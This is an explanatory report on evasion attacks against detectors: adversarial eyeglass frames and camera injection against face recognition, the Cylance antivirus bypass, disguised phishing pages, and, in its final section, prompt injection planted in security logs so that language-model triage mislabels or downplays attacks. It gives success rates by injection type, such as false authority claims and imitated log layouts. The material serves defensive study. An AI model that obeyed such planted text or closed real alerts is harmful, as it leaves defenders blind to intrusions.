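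Modern software turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, divides recent systems into those that compare embeddings by distance and those that compare them by angle. A common measure of the angle is cosine similarity:

> similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

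Here *u* and *v* are the two embeddings. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software accepts the face if the similarity reaches a threshold, so a high score means "genuine", the reverse of the risk scores at the webmail company.

Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The owner's stored embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 0.9.

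| Face at the camera | Embedding | Similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in good light | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | Accepted |
| Owner in poor light | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | Rejected |
| Stranger | (1, 0) | 0.60 | Rejected |
| Stranger in a well-chosen disguise | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | Accepted |

Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would let the owner in even in poor light, but a stranger could then get in with a less convincing disguise. Engineers describe this tradeoff with two rates. The false match rate is the share of impostors the software accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine users it rejects. The false non-match rate corresponds to the false positive rate in intrusion detection.

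A face matcher alone cannot protect a door, because a photograph of the owner also shows the owner's face. Most systems add a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. It may look for the texture of paper or the noise pattern of a screen, or ask the user to blink or turn their head.

An impostor can attack a face recognition system in two places. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the camera something such as a photo, a mask or a disguise. In an injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's signal, so the software receives pictures that the camera never took.

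### Printed spectacle frames

The best-known laboratory attack on face recognition is a presentation attack. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) put patterned paper fronts on ordinary glasses, which made neural networks identify the wearer as someone else.

The researchers started with a network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. Because it could not recognise anyone in their laboratory, they adapted it into two others, one that recognised ten people and one that recognised 143. Both groups included the paper's first three authors, who wore the spectacles. The adapted networks correctly identified the person in about 97% of ordinary test pictures. The attack was white-box, meaning the researchers knew the networks' internal workings.

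Researchers first edited digital pictures and could change any pixel of the face. Every attempt succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 units per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would have obscured such small changes. The researchers therefore restricted the changes to spectacle frames, which covered about 6% of the picture and could be any colour.

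To find a pattern that would make the wearer look like a target *t*, they solved this problem:

> minimise over *r*: Σₓ *L*(*x* + *r*, *t*) + *κ*₁ · *TV*(*r*) + *κ*₂ · *NPS*(*r*)

The researchers added the pattern *r* to each picture *x* of the wearer. The loss *L* is small when the network assigns high confidence to the picture showing *t*. Summing the loss over many pictures favours a pattern that still works when the wearer moves slightly. To avoid recognition without imitating anyone in particular, the researchers maximised the loss for the wearer's own identity. They searched for patterns with a gradient method, as in the attacks on network flows.

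The other two terms account for the limits of the camera and the printer. *TV*, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In a single row of pixels, values of 2, 8 and 2 give 12, while 4, 5 and 4 give 2. Smooth patterns look more natural, and cameras record them more reliably. *NPS*, the non-printability score, is the product of a pixel's distances from all the colours the printer can produce. If the printer could produce only greys of 0.2 and 0.6, a pixel of 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and a pixel of 0.6 would score zero. The constants *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ set how much each term matters.

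The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer in each session. The percentages below are shares of those photographs. The last column counts only photographs for which the network's confidence also passed a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

| Network | Wearer | Avoided recognition | Person imitated | Taken for that person | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
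| 10 people | First author | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97% | First author | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding recognition was clearly easier than impersonation, but it is of little use at a locked door, because the software only admits people it recognises. It helps someone walk past a watchlist camera unnoticed. For entry, the last column matters most, and the results there depended heavily on who was imitating whom.

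The first author needed larger frames to fool the ten-person network. He was the only lab member in its training data who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

These networks identified people from a fixed list of ten, and their probabilities had to add up to 1, so any probability the wearer lost went to the other nine. The attacker has no such advantage against a phone that compares one embedding with one stored embedding, so the attack success rates may not apply to verification. The three wearers also stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with a neutral expression, in a room without outside windows, conditions that resemble those at an office entrance but not on a street.

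Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Face++, without knowing its internals. They trained it on the same ten people and used its three best guesses and confidence scores as feedback. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. A limit of five tries would therefore stop this search. They used only digital pictures and never printed the frames.

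### Later tests with real cameras

*Invisible Mask* (2018) criticized the eyeglass frames as conspicuous and noted that an attacker had to make a new pair for each target. Sharif's team partly addressed the first problem in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), with a method that allows further requirements on the pattern. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, this method learned from pictures of real glasses what an inconspicuous pair looks like. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) describes the team's experiments as small, but even the least successful attempt to avoid recognition worked in 81% of video frames.

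Newer matchers were also vulnerable. ArcFace separates different people's embeddings more strictly than older networks did, but *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) cites work in which physical stickers on the forehead or on glasses fooled it. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test with 50 people in which patterns of light projected onto the face worked against two open-source systems and a commercial one.

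Much of this research concerns avoiding recognition. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) achieved this in a controlled setting, using printed patches and no knowledge of the target model. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) achieved it with patterns on a phone screen, and tested them on commercial services and a real camera. According to the 2026 paper, earlier evaluations rarely included commercial camera systems.

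In 2021, researchers at RealAI, an AI security company that grew out of Tsinghua University, told a newspaper reporter that they had used a single photo of the victim to make special glasses that got them past the face locks of 19 phones in 15 minutes. They said the glasses also got them past the checks in more than ten financial and government apps. RealAI stands to gain from such results, and the newspaper account does not include a success rate or the number of attempts.

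Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tested five matchers, including ArcFace and the celebrity network that Sharif's team had adapted. They used a reflection to lay one person's face over another's, so the camera recorded a blend of the two. They report high impersonation rates, which varied between models, and say the blend also got past liveness checks.

The experiment is less worrying than it sounds. The matchers' thresholds allowed a false match rate of 1% or 5%. At 5%, one stranger in 20 would get in without any attack, which is far too loose for a bank. The researchers also filmed pictures on a laptop screen instead of living people. Showing a face on a screen is itself a standard presentation attack, so a good liveness check should have flagged nearly all of the unaltered faces as fake. The checks flagged fewer than 7% of them. Fitzsimmons and Czajka take this as support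 for using a screen, but it means the experiment shows little about whether the reflection would fool a check that works.

### A prepared video in Shanghai

Two criminals in Shanghai got past a face check without using any special pattern. The US research organisation MITRE records the case in ATLAS, its public database of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, the pair broke into a local government tax system, set up a shell company, sent invoices to supposed clients and fraudulently collected $77 million from 2018 onwards. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) repeats the account in another database.

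Chinese reports support the core of this story but not all of its details. Lan (2021) covered the case in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, after prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district brought charges. The group got past the face check on a government platform for registering companies, registered shell companies in other people's names, and issued false tax invoices through them. It also got past the face check on an app that manages electronic business licences.

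A member of the group said they bought portraits and identity details for 30 yuan each, or less than $5. Software turned each portrait into a video in which the face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth. During the check, a modified phone supplied this video while its real camera stayed off.

The $77 million is almost certainly the total value of the invoices, not what the criminals earned. Lan puts the total written on the invoices, including tax, at more than 500 million yuan. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converts this to $76.2 million and also describes it as the invoices' value. Sellers of false invoices normally receive a fee from the buyer, probably a small part of the amount on the invoice.

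The newspaper also cites a notice from January 2021 in which prosecutors named two defendants, Wu and Zhou, and said they had operated since 2018. In October 2021, *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021) reported from a press conference that those involved in the face checks had been convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. None of these accounts reports the penalties or cites a judgment, and it is unclear whether Wu and Zhou made the videos or only issued the invoices.

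The spectacle frames and the Shanghai video exploit different weaknesses. Sharif and colleagues had to search for a pattern that would make a network misjudge the wearer's face, and one search could take more than four hours on their equipment. In Shanghai, the matcher correctly matched the face in the video to the person whose identity the group had bought, so a more accurate matcher would not have stopped the attack. The weaknesses there were the liveness check, which tested for movements that the video contained, and the assumption that the pictures came from the phone's camera.

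The Shanghai attack is therefore more like the stolen browser profiles than the spectacle frames. The attackers could also sell it as a service. Lan reports prices of 25 to 300 yuan for getting past one app's face check.

### Generated faces in remote identity checks

The Shanghai group had to prepare its video in advance. Current software can generate a realistic moving face, and *SecurityBrief* reports on a newer ATLAS case study in which such a face replaces the camera signal to pass a remote identity check. According to the case study, generated faces can reproduce the movements and image details that such checks test for.

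Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains that the scenario came from a test by an internal team at iProov, which sells identity checks, rather than from a real crime. The test is good evidence that the attack can work. iProov's chief scientist also says that the number of ways to attack identity checks has exploded, but iProov sells protection against such attacks, so it is not a neutral source on how common they are.

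Court cases provide more independent evidence, but only about a few attackers. Cao (2025), in *Personal data breach made criminal offense*, reports on two men whose convictions China's highest court publicised in June 2025. In 2021, Xu bought facial images of about 130 people and software to bypass face checks. He used the software to unblock gaming accounts and rented it out, earning 6,000 yuan in total. Li used Xu's software to reopen blocked social media accounts. They received prison sentences of nine and six months. The small sum Xu earned suggests that such tools were already cheap in 2021, but a check on a gaming account may be much weaker than one at a bank.

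An impostor can also corrupt the reference photo that the software compares with a selfie. MITRE records that a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig for the selfie. The identity service ID.me compared the two pictures and correctly found that they showed the same man. He received at least $3.4 million and was later sentenced to six years and nine months for this and another fraud. The service needed a reference photo from a source that the applicant could not forge, since a better matcher or liveness check would not have stopped him.

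### What the standard tests measure

The ISO/IEC 30107 standard defines presentation attacks, and its third part sets out how to report tests of the systems that detect them. Testers separately measure the share of attacks that the liveness check accepts as genuine and the share of genuine users it rejects as attacks. They also measure the share of impostors who get past both the liveness check and the matcher.

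Suppose 10,000 people apply for an account and 20 of them are impostors wearing masks. The liveness check misses 10% of attacks and wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users, so it stops 18 impostors and about 299 genuine applicants. If the matcher accepts 80% of the masks that get past the liveness check, an impostor has an 8% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. With five independent attempts, the chance rises to 34%. Limiting attempts therefore makes impostors less likely to succeed, but it also locks out some of the genuine applicants who were wrongly rejected.

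A good result in a presentation-attack test does not show that a system resists injection, because the tester shows every fake to the camera. The standard's definition of a presentation attack also excludes other kinds of interference. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), for example, states that its own attack falls outside the definition. A buyer therefore has to ask separately whether anyone has tested the system with pictures that do not come from the camera.

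### Defences and their cost to genuine users

Raising the matcher's threshold is the simplest defence against a disguise, but it can cause the system to reject many genuine users before it stops a good disguise. On the ten-person network, a threshold of 0.85 stopped all ordinary strangers and still accepted 92% of genuine pictures. The larger network also accepted 92% at its threshold of 0.90, but it let in 0.4% of strangers. Stopping them all would have meant accepting only 41% of genuine pictures. Two of Sharif and colleagues' impersonations passed the 0.90 threshold in every photograph.

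Raising the match threshold does not stop an impostor who shows the camera a video of the right person. An unpredictable request, such as asking the user to turn their head in a randomly chosen direction, makes it harder to prepare a video in advance. It may not stop software that can generate the requested movement during the check. Some genuine users also cannot make the movement or do not understand the request.

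The experts Lan interviewed proposed protecting the source of the pictures instead. Phone makers could build in a security module that prevents other software from taking the camera's place, and apps could refuse to run on a simulated phone. Like device-bound credentials, this relies on the hardware. It would not stop someone wearing a mask or printed eyeglass frames in front of a real camera. It could also exclude people with older phones. The experts also suggested 3D face recognition, which could exclude the same people because the phone has to support it.

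Services can reduce the harm from stricter checks by offering another way to prove identity. Shanghai replaced its identity check for company registration on 1 January 2024, partly to prevent registrations in other people's names. The official notice, *关于启用新版登记注册身份验证系统的通告* (2024), does not mention the earlier fraud. It allows people who cannot pass the online check for special reasons to come in person with their identity document, or to send a representative with a notarised authorisation. Genuine applicants can then still register a company, though it takes them longer, and an impostor using this route has to face a clerk or forge a notary's document.

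## Two commercial detectors: an antivirus product and a phishing-page filter

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, got the commercial antivirus product CylancePROTECT to accept most of the malware they gave it. They added harmless text from a video game to each malicious program without changing the program itself. BlackBerry owned Cylance, the company that made the product.

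### An exception for a game

CylancePROTECT used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. As BlackBerry (2019) explained in its response to Skylight, software called a parser extracted features from a file, and a model then calculated a score from them. The model relied heavily on text inside the file, and most programs contain a good deal of text, such as menu labels and error messages.

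A model like this will sometimes flag a harmless program. Games are a likely source of false alarms because many scramble their code to deter cheats, as malware often does to hide from analysts. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, Skylight traced the model's bias to an exception for one game's files, which Cylance may have added to avoid false alarms.

An exception for one exact file stops working as soon as the game's makers release an update. The exception in this product evidently extended to files that merely resembled the game. Once the researchers knew that the model was biased toward a particular game, they could look for the features responsible in their copy of the product.

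Suppose a detector adds 1 point for each suspicious feature, subtracts 3 for each piece of text typical of the game, and blocks any file that scores 10 or more. A malicious program with 20 suspicious features scores 20. Adding four pieces of the game's text lowers the score to 8, so the program passes with all 20 suspicious features still in place. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer had beaten a spam filter in much the same way 15 years earlier, by adding innocent words while keeping the sales pitch.

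In Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), adding the text once got 321 of 384 malicious programs (83.59%) past the detector, and adding it repeatedly raised this to 340 (88.54%). TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 also got through, and that the work took about a week.

BlackBerry denied that this was a "universal" bypass. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and pointed out that the product also monitored memory, scripts and connected devices. If those other components would have stopped some of the programs once they ran, Skylight's percentages overstate the danger to customers, but BlackBerry's statement doesn't include figures for how many they would have stopped.

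The fullest independent record is *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019, VU#489481), from the CERT Coordination Center, which keeps public records of software flaws. The center put the reported success rate at about 85% and noted that Cylance's own tests had found 50%. It considered the effort for an attacker low in either case. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can test each altered program in advance and use only the ones that pass, so the lower rate means only that the attacker must prepare more programs.

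### The repair and its limits

BlackBerry announced a three-part fix on 21 July, three days after Skylight went public. It added controls to the parser to detect tampering with features. It changed the model to detect when certain features had too much influence on the score. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, an approach elShehaby and Matrawy later proposed for network detectors.

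A simple version of the second change would limit how far one kind of feature can move the score. In the example, if the game's text could subtract no more than 5 points, the malicious program would score 15 and stay blocked. This limit might also bring back some of the false alarms that the exception was meant to prevent.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the text Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and that Skylight's method would probably reveal weak features in other companies' products too. It reasoned that similar neural networks had failed in face recognition and self-driving cars. The center said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make tampering harder. Pierazzi and colleagues' altered Android apps, described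 earlier, suggest that it is not much of an obstacle. The center advised security companies to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, which tests security products, to check the repaired version. BlackBerry reported in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019) that the product had caught every altered program, including some that SE Labs had disguised with techniques other than Skylight's. The announcement omits the number of programs and the false positive rate, which matters because a detector can catch more malware simply by flagging more files. It is also unclear whether SE Labs designed any of its techniques specifically to defeat the three changes.

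The next day, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance SmartAV. The two announcements could both be true, because SE Labs tested CylancePROTECT rather than SmartAV. But Cylance had told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the flaw and automatically sent the patch to customers. According to Skylight, the home edition was still vulnerable almost seven weeks after the repair.

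### Phishing pages that a filter found difficult

Ashkenazy and Zini were researchers who could work on one product for a week. To see what criminals do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues first searched a public database of AI incidents for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), and found no real attack that had used gradients to fool a detector. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing filter, which uses deep learning to judge what a web page looks like.

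*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter of this kind, probably the same one. It compares a picture of the page with pictures of well-known brands' websites, since a page that closely resembles a bank's website but doesn't belong to the bank is probably phishing. The filter flags a page if the resemblance is strong and accepts it if weak. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts, because flagging them all automatically would cause too many false alarms.

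Attackers usually benefit from a closer imitation, as when an intruder imitates normal traffic, but a phishing page that copies a bank's page too closely gets caught. It has to look similar enough to fool a customer and different enough to evade the filter.

In July 2022 the filter was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers selected 100 of the others, and two of them tried to work out what the phishers had done to each. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

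| What the researchers saw | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several changes. A hundred of the changes involve the company's name or logo, as one would expect if phishers were trying to weaken the resemblance to a brand. None of the changes requires mathematics. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that such tricks are decades old and still work against deep learning.

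Some evasion methods still work. *TraceScope* (2026) tested two research detectors that rely on finding a logo and reports that they caught at most about 12% of phishing pages without one. The paper's own system, which explores each page and combines several kinds of evidence, including where the page loads its code from, caught only 56% of these pages.

### What is missing from the sample

According to MITRE's record of the case, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, other parts of the company's system still identified the 9,000 pages, so they were not 9,000 successful attacks. It is also uncertain whether the phishers meant to evade detection. A blurry logo may be a deliberate disguise or just a bad copy, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues point out that the only way to be sure would be to ask the person who made the page.

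More seriously, the sample leaves out the pages that fooled the filter completely. Suppose 1,000 phishing pages reach a filter. It flags 700, sends 200 it is unsure about to a queue for analysts, and accepts 100 as harmless. An analyst who studies the queue sees only those 200. The 100 accepted pages stay in the company's records as ordinary web pages unless a victim complains or another system catches them. If a few skilled phishers did use gradients, their pages could easily be among those 100.

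However, an attacker who searches for the smallest change that works will tend to stop just past the threshold, which would put the page in the queue. If many phishers did this, some of their pages should have turned up there. The sample is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread use of gradients, though not against occasional use. Even then, two people judging pages by eye could miss pixel changes too small to see, and might attribute the filter's uncertainty to something more obvious on the same page.

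Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. In their poster about the study, they grant that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods that could recognise such attacks. The title's claim also doesn't rule out systematic searches, because an attacker can carry them out without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose changes to files, but notes that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep whichever works best. Fogla and Lee used a similar search to disguise packets in 2006.

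### The cheapest method that works

The part of the argument about cost is better supported. Apruzzese and colleagues hold that an attacker will choose the cheapest way to reach the goal and will not attack if every way is too expensive. Defenders will give priority to the attacks they consider most likely. This is the optimisation problem from the first section. Researchers usually count queries to the detector or changes to the input, but a criminal also has to pay for people's time.

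A 2021 contest shows how different those measures can be. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to get each past seven detectors without changing how the page looked. A complete set of answers needed at least 70 queries, and ties went to the team that had used fewer. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 but was the first to finish, so an attacker short of time might well prefer its approach. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm.

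The contest rules prohibited blurry logos and other visible changes, so the teams had to work harder than a real phisher might, but they also received the detectors' scores, which a phisher would not. Another of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies shows how much a company can hide. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the upper ones were meant to stop attacks that arrive in large numbers, including repeated queries. Few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. Spammers did not get the result immediately, and it depended on several layers, so they could not easily tell which change had caused it.

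Which method takes the least time depends on how often the attacker expects to use it. Suppose a phisher can disguise a page by hand in 10 minutes, with a 30% chance that the filter accepts it. An automatic search takes 1 minute per page and succeeds 90% of the time, but the tool first takes 40 hours to build. The last column shows the results if building it takes only 4 hours.

| | By hand | Tool that takes 40 hours to build | Tool that takes 4 hours to build |
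|---|---|---|---|
| Time per accepted page, 20 pages made | 33 minutes | 134 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Time per accepted page, 1,000 pages made | 33 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

Working by hand is cheaper than using the expensive tool up to about 83 pages, but the cheap tool costs less than working by hand from the ninth page on. These figures are invented, but they show why evidence from 2022 cannot settle what attackers will do later. One practitioner whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote similarly said that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than the calculation.

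Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

Low-effort attacks do not always work. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) found that some phishing detectors were immune to their most realistic attacks. An attack that changed both the page and the detector's features could reduce the detection rate from 95% to zero, but a phisher normally cannot edit the features.

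### The victim as a second detector

A phishing page that passes the filter still has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed 470 people in the United States screenshots of web pages and asked them whether each page was genuine. Half of the people saw ordinary phishing pages, and half saw altered ones, including some from the set of 100.

| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognised |
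|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing pages | 51% |
| Altered pages by real phishers | 63% |
| Laboratory pages with spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Laboratory pages with other changes | 50% to 56% |

The pages that real phishers had altered fooled 37% of participants, while ordinary phishing pages fooled 49%. To make up for this loss, the alterations would have to raise a page's chance of passing the filter by about a third, for example from 50% to 66%. The alterations are therefore probably worthwhile against a filter that catches nearly every close copy, but not against a weak one.

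The comparison is inexact because the ordinary pages came from a 2018 dataset and imitated 15 brands, while the altered ones dated from 2022 and imitated eight of those brands. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so people who come across such pages unprepared would probably recognise fewer. Draganovic and colleagues did not warn the 126 participants in their own study. Some of the pages that the filter had trouble classifying fooled most participants, even experts in information technology, while others were easy to spot.

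In the laboratory, Yuan, Hao and colleagues evaded their own detector with three kinds of change to phishing pages (small images at the bottom, a visible password and a new background). Participants found these pages no more suspicious than ordinary phishing pages, so future phishers could fool both the filter and the customer. The phishers in the 2022 sample may have settled for clumsy changes because those worked well enough.

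### What practitioners knew

Apruzzese and colleagues began their study after hearing at a 2022 seminar about a survey of people who build machine-learning systems. When asked whether they secured those systems against attack, some had replied, "Why do so?" According to Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 28.7% of the practitioners in that survey reported knowing about such attacks. Earlier studies had similar results. Only five of 28 organisations in a 2020 study had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and participants in a 2021 study said they had never thought about securing their models.

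The people surveyed may have been unconcerned because they had sensible priorities. If criminals get in with stolen passwords, a company has little reason to spend money on defences against gradient-based attacks. But people who have never heard of these attacks are also unlikely to recognise one, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The surveys also cover machine learning in general, and a team that predicts sales has less reason to worry than one that builds an antivirus product.

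The same uncertainty persists in work on intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and argues that expensive defences against them bring little benefit. But it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this and offers no new field data.

### Malware made with AI

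Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of malware with some connection to AI. In its report *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Sara McBroom writes that only 12 of them (3%) had appeared on customers' computers. Most of the rest were researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

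The company's products generated alerts for all 12 malware samples. According to Unit 42, AI had changed how people wrote the malware but not what it did when it ran, so existing detection methods still worked. Seven of the 12 were versions of one ransomware program, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Its developers probably wrote part of it with a language model, and they produced all seven versions within six days.

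The most widespread sample, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations. Its valid digital signature, which is meant to confirm who published a program, at first kept one of the detection methods from flagging it. As with the video game at Cylance, a feature that normally indicates a trustworthy program made the detector less likely to flag the program. Other checks caught the application because its publisher was unusual and its contents looked encrypted.

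These figures probably understate how much attackers use AI. The researchers searched for exact copies of 405 known files, so a copy that differed by a single byte would not have matched. Malware that a criminal wrote with AI but that looked like any other malware would not have been in the collection. Like the analysts at the phishing filter, Unit 42 could study only what somebody had already noticed. The 3% also depends on a very broad definition that included cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. All the data come from customers of a company that sells protection against malware, and the records end in June 2025, 14 months before publication. In November 2026, Unit 42 reported that attackers were using autonomous AI against semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations.

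Unit 42's findings fit the argument that attackers prefer easy methods that work, but AI may change which methods are easy. An AI agent that can write software might reduce the 40 hours in the example to 4, so that a small criminal group could justify a search that was previously worthwhile only for a large one. Automation could also allow many more attempts, which would help attackers even without better disguises. A detector that stops 99% of independent attempts will almost certainly miss at least one in 1,000. Limits on repeated attempts would then become more valuable, at least where the defender can tell that the attempts come from the same attacker.

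## Text planted for language models that read security logs and malware

Defenders use language models too, largely to cut the number of alerts that people have to read. Much of the text these models process comes from attackers, so an intruder can put a message for the model in a web request or a malicious file to try to change its verdict.

### What the models read

Language models are too slow and expensive to examine every event, so they usually run after cheaper detectors. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company network in which 422,509 events a day produced 85 alerts for a language model. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some information about the people and machines involved, and could close the alert or leave it for an analyst. Other systems let the model gather its own evidence. In the tests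 in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the model starts with a single alert and must choose which logs to fetch.

Language models also help examine suspicious files. A program is usually too big for a model to read whole, so ordinary software first extracts the readable text, the operating-system functions the program uses, and details such as its product name. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites VirusTotal and Microsoft's Defender as services that already offer explanations written by a model.

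In one of Canale's tests, Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. It made these mistakes without any planted text, so an attacker who plants some is adding to an error rate that is already high.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it must examine as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Prompt injection exploits this by adding text that makes the model serve the attacker instead of the operator. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the application, emerged in 2022. Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page, followed in 2023.

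An attacker who plants text on a web page has to get the model to read that page, a difficulty that security logs remove. A web server records the address a visitor requests, the browser description sent with the request and any username the visitor tries, and the visitor chooses all three. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it.

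An attacker might try 400 passwords on one account in a minute and write in the username field that the activity is an approved test. A detector that raises an alarm at 100 failed logins will still raise it, but a language model reading the same log may mistake the note for a colleague's explanation.

Older evasion attacks change the features that a detector measures. Even the video game text that got malware past CylancePROTECT worked by lowering a score, regardless of what the text meant. Text planted for a language model can leave every suspicious feature in place and change the model's task, for example from judging a file to obeying a command in it. It can also leave the task unchanged and offer an innocent explanation for the evidence.

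Planting text is much easier for an attacker than delaying packets, which may break the attack or change other features by accident. *ALIBI* (2026), which is unrelated to Choi and colleagues' paper of the same title, distinguishes the code that determines what a program does from the comments and names that only a reader interprets. A comment does nothing when a script runs, so adding one cannot break the attack.

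### Tests on a small model

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well planted text works on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They generated artificial log records in the format of two public datasets and added text to one field of each malicious record. The model had to label a record, summarise it or recommend a response. For each task, they tested four kinds of text against four levels of defence, using 120 malicious records for each of the 48 combinations.

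The first kind of planted text was a plain command to ignore the evidence. The second claimed to come from someone in authority, such as an administrator. The third imitated the layout of the log, so that the record seemed to end and a verdict to follow. The fourth was a command disguised as encoded data. The table gives the attacker's success rate first with no defence, then with the model limited to a fixed set of answers.

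| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 0% / 0% | 7% / 0% | 9% / 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% / 33% | 49% / 24% | 34% / 20% |
| Imitation of the log's layout | 17% / 16% | 96% / 38% | 39% / 10% |
| Command styled as encoded data | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Plain commands never changed a label, probably because developers have trained models to resist them. This result also shows that the model could recognise these attacks, so the 68% is due to the false claim of authority, not the difficulty of the records.

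Summaries were easier to sway than labels, but the researchers also used a broader definition of success for them. A label counted as a success for the attacker only if it was "benign", whereas a summary counted if it left out the attack or played it down. In the worst case, the model almost never wrote an explicit benign label, yet 96% of its summaries were misleading in some way. Software that checks summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of the misleading ones.

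The attacks' average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers, the best defence in the study. These averages make the model look more resistant than it is, because half of the combinations used commands that hardly ever worked. An attacker has no reason to use those commands, and with only the two effective kinds of text, the success rate falls from about 50% to 24%.

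The defence that worked best on average did not work best in every case. Marking each field as untrusted data cut the success rate of false claims of authority on labels from 68% to 15%, but also restricting the model to fixed answers raised the rate to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model forced to choose is more likely to defer to the false authority. A fixed format controls how the model states its conclusion, but the planted text may already have affected that conclusion.

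The study tested one model on artificial logs, and its attacker could not see the verdicts and try again. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulation from earlier research that predicted plain commands would succeed 92% of the time, but the real rate was zero. Results for one generation of models can therefore be a poor guide to the next.

### Newer models and better stories

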